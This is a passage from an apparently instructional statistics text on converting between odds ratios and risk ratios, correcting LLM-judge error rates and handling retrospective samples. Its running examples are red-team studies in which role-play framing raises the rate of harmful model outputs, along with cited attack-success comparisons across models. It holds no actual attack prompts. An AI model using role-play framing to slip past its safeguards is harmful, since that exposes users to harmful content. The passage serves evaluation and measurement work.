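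Bin Safi attributes this to the rubric, which describes evasion partly by its style, such as retreating into fiction or role play, so a grader can mistake a harmful answer inside a story for an evasion. The study did not test this explanation by changing the rubric. If it is right, flags are least reliable for the kind of exposure in the red-team example. The twelvefold figure is only a rough guide, because the counts for some families are small and the reference grader is not ground truth.

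### Correcting the rate of harm for a judge's errors

If the analyst knows the sensitivity and the false positive rate, a standard formula recovers the outcome prevalence P from the share of transcripts flagged. Flags come from harmful transcripts that the judge catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × P + false positive rate × (1 − P)

Solving for P gives

P = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

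This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimating both error rates from responses that people have also labelled. In the everyday log with a false positive rate of 0.5%, the classifier flags 0.659% of conversations, over three times the true rate of harm. The formula gives (0.659% − 0.5%) / (80% − 0.5%) = 0.2%, which is the true rate.

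The example also shows that when harm is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can greatly change the corrected estimate. If the analyst had estimated that rate at 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the estimate of P would have been 0.07%, and at 0.7% it would have been negative. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the flag rate and both error rates. By their variance formula, estimating the false positive rate from 1,000 harmless transcripts would alone give the estimate of P a standard error of 0.28 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.2% the analyst is trying to measure.

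Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest handles false positives in daily monitoring. When 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half the detections false, so their prompts for the LLM judge aim above all to reduce false positives. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

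Missed cases and false alarms can nearly cancel in an overall rate and still distort a comparison between groups. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security study of add-ons for AI agents, flagged 26.1% of them as vulnerable. A check of 200 add-ons found a sensitivity of 82.5% and a false positive rate of 5.8%, and correcting for these errors raised the estimate only to 26.5%. But if a feature found in half the add-ons tripled the risk of a vulnerability, the same error rates would lower the RR from 3 to 2.3 and the OR from 4.3 to 3.0.

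To correct a comparison, the analyst needs the error rates for each exposure group. The classifier described earlier catches 90% of framed harm and 45% of unframed harm, and it flags 54% of framed conversations and 9% of unframed ones. Dividing both flag rates by its overall sensitivity of 79% gives estimated risks of 69% and 11%, which leaves the RR at 6 and raises the OR from 12 to 17. Dividing each flag rate by its own group's sensitivity gives the true risks of 60% and 20%.

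Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can even reverse a result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on questions with known answers. In biology, the judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. In one comparison, the shared correction put the wrong model ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Fiedler shows that the bias from mismatched error rates grows as the judge gets closer to guessing.

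Gilbert and colleagues set out formulas that use sensitivity and specificity to recalculate the cells of a two-by-two table, but *Adjusting for outcome misclassification* (2013) warns that such formulas can give badly biased results if they ignore the sampling. Suppose the red team's classifier catches 80% of harm in both groups, and the analyst draws a retrospective sample of 10% of the flagged conversations and 5% of the unflagged ones. The table then has 240 framed and 80 unframed cases, with 130 framed and 210 unframed controls, and the OR is 4.8. Correcting this table with a sensitivity of 80% gives an OR of 8.1, which is further from the true OR of 6. The sample includes missed harm at only half the rate of flagged harm, so the sensitivity within the sample is 89%, and using that figure gives the correct OR. An analyst who knows the two sampling fractions can also scale the table up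 to the full log before correcting it with the 80% sensitivity.

### What a human-checked subsample can fix

The most direct remedy is to have people read random subsamples of both flagged and unflagged transcripts, drawn separately from the exposed and unexposed groups. An analyst can then estimate, for each group, how many flagged transcripts are false positives and how much harm the classifier missed. Checking only the flagged transcripts would not reveal the missed harm.

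With sensitivities of 90% and 45%, the classifier leaves 2,300 framed and 4,550 unframed conversations unflagged. If people read 200 from each group, they should find about 26 harmful framed conversations and 24 harmful unframed ones. Scaled up to all the unflagged conversations, that is about 299 and 546 missed. Adding these to the 2,700 and 450 that the classifier caught gives 2,999 and 996 harmful conversations, almost exactly the true figures, and the OR returns to 6. The same counts also give the two risks, and so the RR. The estimate would vary from one subsample to another, but reading these 400 conversations would remove a twofold error in the OR, whereas a larger set of flagged transcripts would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

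If people have time to check only some of the cases, the analyst can still use the rest. Dai and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Case-Control Studies with Contaminated Case Pools*, predict the true status of the unchecked cases from other information about them and then correct for errors in the predictions.

When harm is rare, checking the unflagged transcripts is much less informative. In the everyday log, the classifier misses 400 harmful conversations among about 993,000 unflagged ones, so people would have to read about 25,000 to find ten. Finding none in a sample also doesn't rule out harm in the rest of the log. The clinicians in Stamatis's audit found no failures in 600 random conversations, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.5%, or about 100 failures in the log of 20,000.

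Pinterest's method finds violations more efficiently by using a separate model to give each item a risk score. The system samples high-scoring items more often, with known probabilities, then weights each item to correct for the oversampling. Oversampling raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Dobi and colleagues draw their human-checked subsample the same way, because examples chosen for convenience can give misleading error rates if the judge does worse on some kinds of content than on others.

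Human labels also contain errors. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of annotators using the same written guidelines agreed on 85% of the Qwen responses they both read and 79% of the Gemma ones. If annotators disagree because the definition of harm is unclear, reading more transcripts won't help until someone clarifies the definition.

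## Odds ratios from regression models

Most of the odds ratios so far have come from two-by-two tables, but published ones often come from logistic regression, a model that relates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome to several features at once. For example, an analyst can use it to examine how role play relates to harm among conversations on the same topic. The resulting OR can be much further from the risk ratio than the OR from the two-by-two table.

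### What a coefficient means

Logistic regression uses the natural logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, so the model never predicts a risk below 0% or above 100%. For the red team it is

log odds of harm = a + b × framed

where "framed" is 1 for conversations with role play and 0 for the rest. The intercept, a, is the log odds for unframed conversations, ln(0.25) = −1.39. The coefficient, b, is the log odds ratio, ln(6) = 1.79, so e^b gives back the OR of 6. With more features, the model adds a term for each. Then b compares framed and unframed conversations that have the same values of all the other features.

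In the red team's retrospective sample, which contains 10% of the harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones, the odds of harm are twice their true value in both groups. Doubling the odds adds ln(2) = 0.69 to the log odds, so the intercept a rises from −1.39 to −0.69 and b stays at 1.79. In general, if the model is right, sampling by outcome shifts only the intercept. Prentice and Pyke published this result in 1979, and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains it. Kagan showed in 2001 that only the logistic form has this property.

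If the model is wrong, the other coefficients can change too. In *Local case-control sampling*, Fithian and Hastie (2013) invent a population in which half the people eat oatmeal and a tenth have a family history of some rare disease. Oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 20 for people with the family history and divides them by about 150 for everyone else. A model with a single coefficient for oatmeal can't describe both effects. When fitted to the whole population, it gives an OR of 4.0. When fitted to equal numbers of cases and controls, it gives 0.44, so oatmeal appears to protect people.

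The sign changes because logistic regression gives the most weight to people whose risk is near 50%, where a change in the log odds changes the risk most. In the whole population, only people with the family history have risks high enough to influence the fit much. A sample with equal numbers of cases and controls raises everyone's odds, so the other 90% begin to influence it too.

The red-team analyst's two-by-two table gave an OR of 6 with either 60 or 3,000 controls. A regression with several features won't necessarily give the same OR for both, and *Sequential Testing for Assessing the Incremental Value of Biomarkers* (2025) notes that logistic models are often wrong in practice. One check is to refit the model with a small random share of the controls. If b changes by more than chance would explain, the model probably needs another term, such as one that lets the effect of role play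 differ by topic.

### Averaging changes the odds ratio

Even a correct regression model can give an OR that differs from the one in the plain table. Suppose a second red team has two equal-sized sets of prompts, one on topics where the AI model's safeguards are weak and one on topics where they are strong. The team runs every prompt both with and without role play.

| Prompts | Risk, framed | Risk, unframed | RR | OR |
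|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly guarded topics | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 6 |
| Well-guarded topics | 40% | 10% | 4 | 6 |
| Both sets | 65% | 35% | 1.86 | 3.45 |

The OR is 6 in each set but 3.45 in the two combined because ORs are non-collapsible, meaning the overall OR need not be any kind of average of the ORs in the groups. Confounding can't be the reason, since it requires another feature to be linked with both the exposure and the outcome, and here the framed and unframed conversations use exactly the same prompts.

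The RR is collapsible. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024) show in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* that the overall RR is an average of the groups' RRs, weighted by group size and baseline risk. For the two equal-sized sets, the overall RR is (60 × 1.5 + 10 × 4) / (60 + 10) = 1.86.

Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, explain the difference with a curve. An OR of 6 turns a baseline risk x into a risk of 6x / (1 + 5x), which rises steeply at first and flattens as it approaches 100%. At the average baseline of 35%, the formula gives 76%. The average of the two framed risks is only 65%, because the curve is flatter at 60% than at 10%, so the overall OR is below 6. An RR multiplies every baseline by the same number, which makes a straight line, so averaging before or after applying it gives the same result.

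In an extreme example by Daniel and colleagues, a treatment has an OR of 10 for every patient but only about 1.6 overall. Most patients have a baseline risk so close to 0% or 100% that the treatment hardly changes their risk. When the OR is the same in every group and there is no confounding, the overall OR is never further from 1 than the OR within the groups.

A low overall rate of harm doesn't prevent this. Colnet and colleagues describe an invented trial of 2,200 people in which only 5.5% have the outcome. The OR, calculated in the same direction as the red team's, is 6 among both women and men but 3.9 overall. The trial includes only 200 women, but their risks are 60% and 20%, the same as in the first red team's data.

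Pearce thinks epidemiologists seldom need to worry about non-collapsibility, because it is large only when the odds are well above 1 in at least some subgroups. In his example, 22.5% of people fall ill, and adjusting for sex raises the OR only from 2.43 to 2.50. His conclusion also applies to rare failures in everyday traffic if they are rare in every subgroup, but not to jailbreak benchmarks, in which some prompts succeed most of the time.

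He also points out that a case-control OR is collapsible if the controls come from the whole base population, since it then estimates the RR.

### When adjustment changes the odds ratio

Analysts often check for confounding by adding a feature to the model and seeing whether the OR changes. For the second red team, adding topic would change the OR from 3.45 to 6, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that topic had confounded the comparison.

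The method can also miss real confounding. Suppose the team framed 62% of the conversations on weakly guarded topics and 38% of those on well-guarded topics. The risks would then be 71% with framing and 29% without, so the overall OR would be 6.0. Adding the topic to the model would not change it, because the confounding raises the overall OR by just enough to cancel the effect of averaging. But the overall RR would be 2.45 instead of 1.86, because the framed conversations would more often be on weakly guarded topics.

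### One odds ratio, different risk ratios

A regression of the second red team's data would give one OR, 6, for both sets of prompts. Role play makes a harmful output 1.5 times as likely on weakly guarded topics and 4 times as likely on well-guarded ones, but adds 30 percentage points to the probability in both. A reader who sees only the OR might miss the difference in risk ratios and conclude that role play matters equally in both sets. Because whether the effect varies by topic depends on the measure, Colnet and colleagues recommend naming the measure when saying that an effect varies.

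The RR can also be constant while the OR varies. In *Distributional interaction*, Campbell, Gatto and Schwartz (2005) imagine a study in which people who take little aspirin are three times as likely to have polyps, whether or not they have a high-risk gene. Polyps are more common with the gene, so the OR is 9.0 with it and 3.9 without it. A researcher who looked only at ORs could conclude that the gene makes low aspirin intake more harmful in relative terms.

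Campbell and colleagues found a similar gap in a real study of workers exposed to vinyl chloride. High exposure had an OR of 4.80 for a marker of genetic damage among workers with one genotype and 1.65 among those with another. The RRs were 1.76 and 1.42. (The study was small, with only two people in one of the cells.)

### Three ratios from one red-teaming study

A single red-teaming study can show all of these effects. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 363 adversarial prompts, each in US English and Mexican Spanish and in text-only and image versions. Nine native speakers of each language rated every response in that language, giving 52,272 ratings. Any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack, so the attack success rate (ASR) here is a share of ratings.

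In English, the ASR was 50.5% for Mistral's Pixtral Large and 11.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A harmful rating was therefore 4.5 times as likely for Pixtral. The crude OR, calculated directly from the two ASRs, is 8.0. The OR from the study's regression model is 22, with a 95% interval of 19.5 to 24.6.

The odds ratio of 8.0 is larger than the risk ratio of 4.5 because the outcome is common. The further rise to 22 comes mainly from the model's random intercepts, which give each prompt and each rater its own baseline by adding a number to the log odds. The model assumes that these numbers follow bell curves. The OR of 22 compares Pixtral with Claude on the same prompt, as judged by the same rater, while the OR of 8.0 compares them across all prompts and raters.

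Both models received every prompt, and the same nine people rated all the English responses, so differences between prompts or raters can't have confounded the comparison. But the prompts differed greatly in how well they worked. The bell curve for prompts has a standard deviation of 1.74 in log odds, so a prompt one standard deviation above average has 5.7 times an average prompt's odds of success.

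An approximation by Zeger and colleagues, which *Multilevel logistic regression modelling to quantify variation in malaria prevalence in Ethiopia* uses for survey data, estimates how much such differences matter. If s is the standard deviation of the random intercepts, then

overall coefficient ≈ b / √(1 + 0.346 × s²)

The coefficient for Pixtral against Claude is 3.09, which is an OR of 22. With s = 1.74, the formula reduces the coefficient to 2.16, which is an OR of 8.7. Differences between prompts therefore account for nearly all of the gap between 22 and 8.0. Differences between raters and the other features in the model probably explain some of the rest.

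The gaps are smaller when the models' success rates are closer together:

| Comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude's ASR | Other model's ASR | RR | Crude OR | Model OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 11.3% | 18.1% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Omni, English | 11.3% | 31.2% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Pixtral Large, English | 11.3% | 50.5% | 4.5 | 8.0 | 22 |
| Pixtral Large, Spanish | 11.4% | 32.0% | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
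| Qwen Omni, Spanish | 11.4% | 35.6% | 3.1 | 4.3 | 7.8 |

An OR of 22 also corresponds to different RRs on different prompts. If Claude's risk on a prompt is 1%, Pixtral's is 18%, which is 18 times as high. If Claude's is 10%, Pixtral's is 71%, which is 7 times as high. If Claude's is 50%, Pixtral's is 96%, which is less than twice as high.

The study's comparison of languages shows how the OR can make two similar effects look different. For Spanish against English, the model gives an OR of 0.38 for Pixtral and 0.53 for GPT-5, which suggests that Spanish prompts weakened attacks on Pixtral much more. But Pixtral's ASR fell by 37% (from 50.5% to 32.0%) and GPT-5's by 38% (from 18.1% to 11.2%). In percentage points, Pixtral's fall was much larger, 18.5 against 6.9. (Different people rated the two languages, so the raters may account for part of either fall.)

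Ford and colleagues argue that prompt-level analyses should replace aggregate ASRs as the standard way to report results. They found that prompts explained more of the variation in outcomes than models, so an ASR depends heavily on which prompts a benchmark includes. That is a good reason to model the prompts but not to leave out the ASRs, since a reader who had only the OR of 22 could not have worked out that harmful ratings were 4.5 times as likely.

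The gap is even larger in an earlier study of the previous generation of models, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), which compared Pixtral 12B with GPT-4o. On prompts with images, the ASRs were 61.2% and 8.4%, so the RR is 7.3 and the crude OR is 17. The paper's text gives a regression coefficient of 4.27 (an OR of about 72), but its full results table gives 4.67, with an interval of 4.52 to 4.81 (an OR of about 107). The 4.27 is probably a misprint, because the predicted risks elsewhere in the paper match 4.67.

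Neither study used a retrospective sample. Raters judged every response and both papers publish the ASRs, so readers can make these checks. If an analyst had instead sampled the English ratings by outcome, a two-by-two table would have given an OR of about 8 for Pixtral against Claude, and a regression that accounted for prompts and raters would have given an OR closer to 22.

### From a regression model back to a risk ratio

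An analyst who has a logistic model for a full set of transcripts can get an RR from it by marginal standardisation. Hemming, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Covariate adjustment in cluster randomised trials*, describe three steps:

1. Fit the model with the exposure and the other features.
2. Use the model to predict the risk for every transcript twice, once as if it had the exposure and once as if it did not.
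3. Average each set of predictions and compare the two averages.

As *A simulation study of regression approaches for estimating risk ratios* writes it,

RR = (sum of predicted risks if all were exposed) / (sum of predicted risks if none were)

For the second red team, the model predicts framed risks of 90% and 40%, which average 65%, and unframed risks of 60% and 10%, which average 35%. The standardised RR is 65/35 = 1.86. Standardisation removes confounding by topic because the analyst averages the framed and unframed risks over the same prompts, so the RR would still be 1.86 if the team had used role play more often on weakly guarded topics. Daniel and colleagues would call this result adjusted but not conditional, since it takes topic into account but describes the effect over all the prompts.

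The standardised RR depends on which prompts go into the average. If only 10% of the prompts were on weakly guarded topics, the average risks would be 45% and 15%, and the RR would be 3.0. If 90% were, the RR would be 1.55. The model's OR would be 6 in both cases. An analyst should therefore average over the prompts that matter for the question, such as a benchmark's full list or a random sample of real traffic, and state which prompts were used.

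Random intercepts make the second step harder. The simplest approach is to set them all to zero, which gives the risk for an average prompt and an average rater. For average intercepts, Van Doren and Ford predict risks of 69.7% for Pixtral 12B and 2.1% for GPT-4o on prompts with images. Dividing these gives an RR of 33, over four times the RR of 7.3 calculated from the ASRs. GPT-4o's average risk is much higher than its risk on an average prompt, because a minority of very effective prompts accounts for much of its harm.

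To get the average risk, the analyst has to predict a risk at each intercept and then average the risks. Hemming and colleagues list two ways to do this. The analyst can use the estimated intercept for each group in the data (here, each prompt and rater), which suits a fixed benchmark, or average over the whole bell curve, which is better for new prompts of a similar kind. Averaging over the curves for prompts and raters with Zeger's approximation changes the risks from 69.7% and 2.1% to about 63% and 7.8%. This gives an RR of about 8, close to the observed 7.3.

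In a retrospective sample, the shifted intercept makes every predicted risk wrong, even when the coefficients are right. Standardising the predicted risks from the first red team's sample would only reproduce the meaningless ratio of row shares, 2.25. The analyst must correct the intercept before predicting risks, and then average them over the base population instead of the sample.

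## Recovering the risk ratio from a retrospective sample

The red-team analyst's 400 cases and 300 controls give an OR of 6, but they aren't enough to calculate the RR, which is 3. The analyst can calculate it with any one of three facts about the base population: the share of transcripts with the exposure, the share that are harmful, or the risk among the unexposed. A rough range for the share that are harmful considerably narrows the possible values of the RR, and the sample rules out some values even without outside information.

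### Counting the exposure in the full log

Exposure is often easier to detect than harm. A script can check all 10,000 conversations for role-play framings, while labelling harm takes a careful reader. Half of the conversations have such a framing, so the exposure odds in the log are 1. Dividing the cases' exposure odds of 3 by 1 gives a risk ratio of 3. The same calculation works with the exposure odds of controls drawn from all transcripts.

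An analyst with a full count needs no controls. Yada writes the formula in terms of the cases and the exposure prevalence, e:

RR = (exposed cases / unexposed cases) × (1 − e) / e

If e comes from a full count, the standard error of the logarithm of the RR is √(1/300 + 1/100), which gives a 95% interval of 2.4 to 3.8. If e comes from a random sample of 500 conversations, 250 of them framed, the standard error becomes √(1/300 + 1/100 + 1/250 + 1/250) and the interval widens to 2.3 to 4.0. Yada tested this kind of interval by simulation, with a true RR of 3 and a million trials for each of twelve combinations of risk and sample size. The interval contained the true value in between 93.9% and 97.0% of trials.

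Social scientists use the same design when a census can supply the denominator. Jun and Lee (2021), in *Causal inference under outcome-based sampling with monotonicity assumptions*, call it case-population sampling. In one of their examples, the cases come from a survey of Rio de Janeiro's drug gangs, and Brazil's 2000 census supplies the comparison group. An earlier paper called such comparison groups "contaminated" because they include some cases. Jun and Lee find the name ironic because including those cases makes the RR recoverable.

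The estimate is most vulnerable to errors in the exposure detector. Suppose the script misses a fifth of the framed conversations and counts only 4,000, so the exposure odds in the log are 0.67. If the analyst reads the cases by hand and finds all 300 framed ones, the estimated RR is 3/0.67 = 4.5. If the script also classifies the cases, it finds 240 framed and 160 unframed, and the estimate is 1.5/0.67 = 2.25. Both estimates are wrong, but using the script for both the log and the cases doesn't exaggerate the effect, provided it makes the same errors in harmful and harmless conversations.

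An analyst who also has the harmless controls can recover the outcome prevalence. The framed share is 75% among the cases, 33.3% among the controls and 50% in the log. The log is a mixture of harmful and harmless conversations, so the outcome prevalence must be (50 − 33.3) / (75 − 33.3) = 40%. With a sample of this size, the estimate has a 95% interval of about 31% to 49%. It would be much less precise if the exposure were almost equally common among cases and controls, because the denominator would be close to zero.

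### Knowing how much of the log is harmful

Suppose instead that the analyst can't count the exposure but knows that 40% of the conversations are harmful, perhaps because the red team reported an overall ASR. (If the ASR comes from an automated judge, the analyst should first correct it for the judge's errors.) Bayes' theorem then gives the risk in each group. With P for the outcome prevalence,

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P / [P(E|H) × P + P(E|N) × (1 − P)]

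For framed conversations this is 0.75 × 0.4 / (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.333 × 0.6) = 0.3/0.5, or 60%. For unframed ones it is 0.25 × 0.4 / (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.667 × 0.6) = 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The risk ratio is 60%/20%, or 3.

The analyst now has both risks, which Yada's formula does not provide. A risk ratio of 3 could come from risks of 60% and 20% or of 0.6% and 0.2%. Here the risks are 60% and 20%, so the risk difference (the exposed risk minus the baseline risk) is 40 percentage points.

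Weighting gives the same answer. If the sample includes 10% of cases and 5% of controls, each sampled case represents 10 conversations and each sampled control represents 20, so multiplying the counts by these weights restores the original table. An analyst who knows P and the number of sampled cases and controls can calculate the relative weights, so, given those counts, knowing P is equivalent to knowing the ratio of the sampling fractions.

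In a logistic regression, the analyst can correct the intercept. King and Zeng subtract

ln{[(1 − P) / P] × [ȳ / (1 − ȳ)]}

from it, where ȳ is the share of cases in the sample. Here ȳ is 400/700, so the second bracket is 4/3. The first is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Their product is 2, so the correction is ln(2) = 0.69, which undoes the shift caused by the sampling. The log odds for unframed conversations move from −0.69 back to −1.39, a risk of 20%. Adding the coefficient of 1.79 gives 0.41 for framed conversations, a risk of 60%. With more features in the model, marginal standardisation can then give the RR.

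A third method estimates the risk ratio directly, so the logistic model's results need no conversion. Ning, Lam and Reilly (2022), in *Estimating risk ratio from any standard epidemiological design by doubling the cases*, add a second copy of every case to the data, labelled as a non-case, and then fit a weighted logistic regression. The copies make the denominator of the odds the whole group. In the weighted red-team data, the framed "odds" become 3,000 / (2,000 + 3,000) = 0.6 and the unframed "odds" become 1,000 / (4,000 + 1,000) = 0.2, so the odds ratio in the software's output is the RR of 3. Diaz-Quijano had proposed the same method for complete data, but his confidence intervals were too wide because the software treats each copy as a new observation. Ning and colleagues derive a standard error that corrects for this and extend the method to retrospective samples.

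They tested the method on simulated populations in which 10% to 40% of people had the outcome, and then on 547,466 Swedish births, looking for risk factors for jaundice in newborns. The estimates agreed with those from a model that estimates the risk ratio directly. Ordinary logistic regression overstated the risk ratio even though jaundice was uncommon.

### When the prevalence is only a range

Often the analyst can say only that somewhere between 30% and 50% of the conversations are harmful. For this sample, Bayes' theorem reduces to RR = 3 × (8 − 5P) / (4 + 5P), and each value of P implies a complete set of results:

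| Outcome prevalence | Framed risk | Unframed risk | RR | Risk difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 20% | 4% | 5.0 | 16 |
| 30% | 49% | 14% | 3.5 | 35 |
| 40% | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 40 |
| 50% | 69% | 27% | 2.5 | 42 |
| 70% | 84% | 47% | 1.8 | 37 |
| 90% | 95% | 77% | 1.2 | 18 |

The RR moves in one direction as P rises, so King and Zeng use its values at the two ends of the range as bounds. If P is between 30% and 50%, the RR is between about 2.5 and 3.5. This excludes an RR of 6, no matter how little the analyst trusts the midpoint.

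The risk difference rises and then falls as P increases, peaking at 42 points when P is 52%, so calculating it only at the ends of a range for P can miss the maximum. If P ranges from 40% to 70%, the risk difference is 40 points at the low end and 37 at the high end, but its upper bound is 42.

King and Zeng show how assuming a range for how common an outcome is can narrow the possible RR, using an example about smoking and heart disease from the economist Charles Manski. If nothing is known about how common heart disease is, the RR could be anywhere from 1 to about 1.6. Once they assume that between 5% and 15% of people have it, the RR must lie between 1.46 and 1.53, and the risk difference between 2.1 and 5.6 percentage points.

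Jun and Lee prove that when only an upper limit on P is known, the RR lies between the OR and the RR calculated at that limit. If the red-team analyst were sure only that at most half the conversations were harmful, the RR would be between 2.5 and 6. With a limit of 1%, it would be between 5.9 and 6, so the analyst would have no reason to look for a better figure.

The same limit is far less informative for the log with the jailbreak template, in which 92% of harmful conversations and 0.4% of harmless ones used the template. There a limit of 1% leaves the RR anywhere between about 900 and 3,000. Calculating the bounds is therefore a better test of the rare event assumption than any cut-off, since it uses the exposure shares in the sample as well as the prevalence. (Jun and Lee offer a milder example, with exposure shares of 70% and 10% and a prevalence of 1%, as a case where the approximation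 can be poor. The OR is 21 and the RR 19.7, a gap of 7%, which most analysts would accept.)

### With no information about prevalence

If P could be anything between 0 and 1, the RR could be anything between 1 and the OR, here 1 to 6. The risks themselves could be almost anything. It may seem that the sample then says nothing about the risk difference either, but Manski showed that it sets a limit. King and Zeng reduced Manski's complicated expression to a short one. For an OR above 1, the risk difference lies between 0 and

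(√OR − 1) / (√OR + 1)

For an OR of 6, this is 1.45/3.45 = 0.42. So, apart from sampling error, role play can add at most 42 percentage points to the risk, whatever the prevalence.

The limit comes from the shape of the logistic curve. A fixed OR shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, which changes the risk most when the two risks are equally far above and below 50%. Then p₁ = 1 − p₀, so the two odds are reciprocals and the exposed odds equal √OR. With an OR of 6, the exposed risk is 71% and the unexposed risk is 29%.

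These bounds always include an RR of 1 and a risk difference of 0, however strong the association in the sample. King and Zeng think this is one reason researchers have been reluctant to use them. The bounds can still refute claims. If the sample is large enough, an analyst who finds an OR of 6 can reject the claims that role play "adds 60 points" and that it "makes harm ten times as likely".

Jun and Lee extend the upper bound to the causal effect. They assume that the exposure never prevents the outcome, and that if both groups had been exposed, or neither had, the outcome would have been at least as likely in the group that was actually exposed. For the red team, this would mean that role play never turns a harmful response into a harmless one, and that testers tended to use it on requests that were more likely to succeed anyway. Under these assumptions, the OR is the largest causal RR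 compatible with the data. In their study of admission to a selective university in Pakistan, they concluded on this basis that attending a private school less than doubled the chance of entry. The first assumption is doubtful for language models, because a framing may also make a model refuse some requests it would otherwise have complied with.

### How uncertainty about prevalence enters the interval

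The bounds so far are calculated as if the sample's exposure shares were exact. But the RR estimate is subject to both sampling error and uncertainty about the prevalence, and collecting more cases and controls reduces only the sampling error.

If P is exactly 40%, the 95% interval for the RR is 2.4 to 3.7. If P comes from labelling random conversations, its sampling error adds to the variance. With 500 random conversations, the interval still rounds to 2.4 to 3.7, and with 50 it is roughly 2.2 to 4.1. The red-team analyst would therefore gain more from a day labelling 50 random transcripts than from a month adding cases.

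When the range for P doesn't come from a sample, King and Zeng use simulation. They draw many plausible sets of coefficients from the fitted model, calculate the lower and upper bounds for each, and take the low percentile of the lower bounds and the high percentile of the upper bounds. For the red team and a range of 30% to 50%, this gives an interval of about 2.1 to 4.5. Its true coverage is at least 95% if P is in the range. If the sample grew without limit, the interval would shrink only to 2.5 to 3.5.

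A Bayesian would put a probability distribution on P instead. King and Zeng support this when the analyst has good prior information, but warn that the data can't correct a bad prior, because a retrospective sample contains no information about P. A deliberately vague prior doesn't solve the problem either. A uniform prior from 0 to 1 implies an expected prevalence of 50%, which is a strong assumption about how common harmful outputs are in a chat log. King and Zeng prefer to state a range for P and report results that hold for every probability distribution over that range.

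They tried this on a study of bacterial pneumonia in people with HIV, with 350 cases and 700 controls. The original researchers had reported only odds ratios, but they also cited earlier studies that put the share of patients who get pneumonia between 9.7% and 29%. King and Zeng gave this range 99% of the probability and spread the rest over values outside it, up to 60%. These are their 95% intervals for three of the four risk factors:

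| | Injecting drugs | Smoking | Cirrhosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1.44–2.70 | 1.81–3.64 | 1.01–2.49 |
| RR | 1.31–2.45 | 1.52–3.13 | 1.03–2.17 |
| Risk difference (points) | 3–19 | 5–27 | 0–20 |
| Risk without the factor | 5–26% | 5–26% | 8–31% |
| Risk with the factor | 10–38% | 13–47% | 10–50% |

The RR intervals are only a little lower than those for the OR, so a reader who had confused the two would not have gone far wrong. The last three rows are the real gain, because the original article gave no absolute risks. They are wide mainly because the range for the prevalence is threefold. (The lower limit for cirrhosis is higher for the RR than for the OR, which is impossible for exact figures. It probably reflects noise in the simulation, which used 1,000 draws.)

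### Converting with a known baseline risk

Sometimes the analyst knows the baseline risk, p₀, but not the overall prevalence. A developer might have published the success rate of plain requests, for example. Zhang and Yu (1998), in *What's the Relative Risk?*, popularised a formula for this case:

RR = OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR)

This formula is the inflation factor rearranged. For the red team, it gives an RR of 6 / (0.8 + 1.2) = 3. The result is quite sensitive to p₀. A baseline of 10% would give an RR of 4, and 30% would give 2.4, so a baseline from a different set of prompts could easily mislead.

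The formula is exact for a plain two-by-two table, but Zhang and Yu proposed it for adjusted odds ratios from logistic regression, and that use has drawn heavy criticism. One of their examples compares two hospitals' death rates among very small newborns. The crude rates were 18% and 24%, but adjusting for how ill the babies were gave an OR of 3.27 for the first hospital. Using the second hospital's 24% as p₀ gives an RR of 2.12. But this calculation combines an odds ratio for equally ill babies with a death rate averaged over babies whose illness varied in severity.

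The second red team's results show the problem without confounding. At the average unframed risk of 35%, the formula converts the OR of 6 to 6 / (0.65 + 2.1) = 2.18, but the overall RR is 1.86. With each set's own baseline risk, the formula gives the correct RRs of 1.5 and 4.

McNutt and colleagues made this criticism in 2003, and *Comparison of robustness to outliers between robust poisson models and log-binomial models* says they found bias in both the estimates and the confidence intervals. *A Modified Poisson Regression Approach to Prospective Studies with Binary Data* (Zou, 2004) gives an example in which the RR is 2.0 in each of two groups but the converted OR is 2.98. With ten times as much data, the converted confidence interval is 2.68 to 3.25, which excludes 2.0.

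Zhang and Yu's confidence intervals can also be too narrow, because they convert both limits of the OR with the same formula, which treats p₀ as exact. In one of their own simulated cohorts, where the true RR was 3.0, this gave an interval of 2.8 to 3.0, while a standard method for stratified data gave 2.6 to 3.4. If the red-team analyst estimated p₀ from 100 random unframed conversations and found 20 harmful, the baseline could plausibly be from 12% to 28%. That uncertainty alone would put the RR between 2.5 and 3.75.

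Zhang and Yu recommended the standard method, the Mantel–Haenszel estimate, whenever feasible. Their formula remains reasonable for a crude odds ratio, or within a subgroup whose baseline risk the analyst knows.

### The square root of the odds ratio

Tyler VanderWeele suggested taking the square root of the OR to approximate the risk ratio when a reader has only the published OR and a sense that the outcome was common. If the OR is 6 and the risk ratio is 3, the square root is 2.45, which is much closer to the risk ratio than the OR is.

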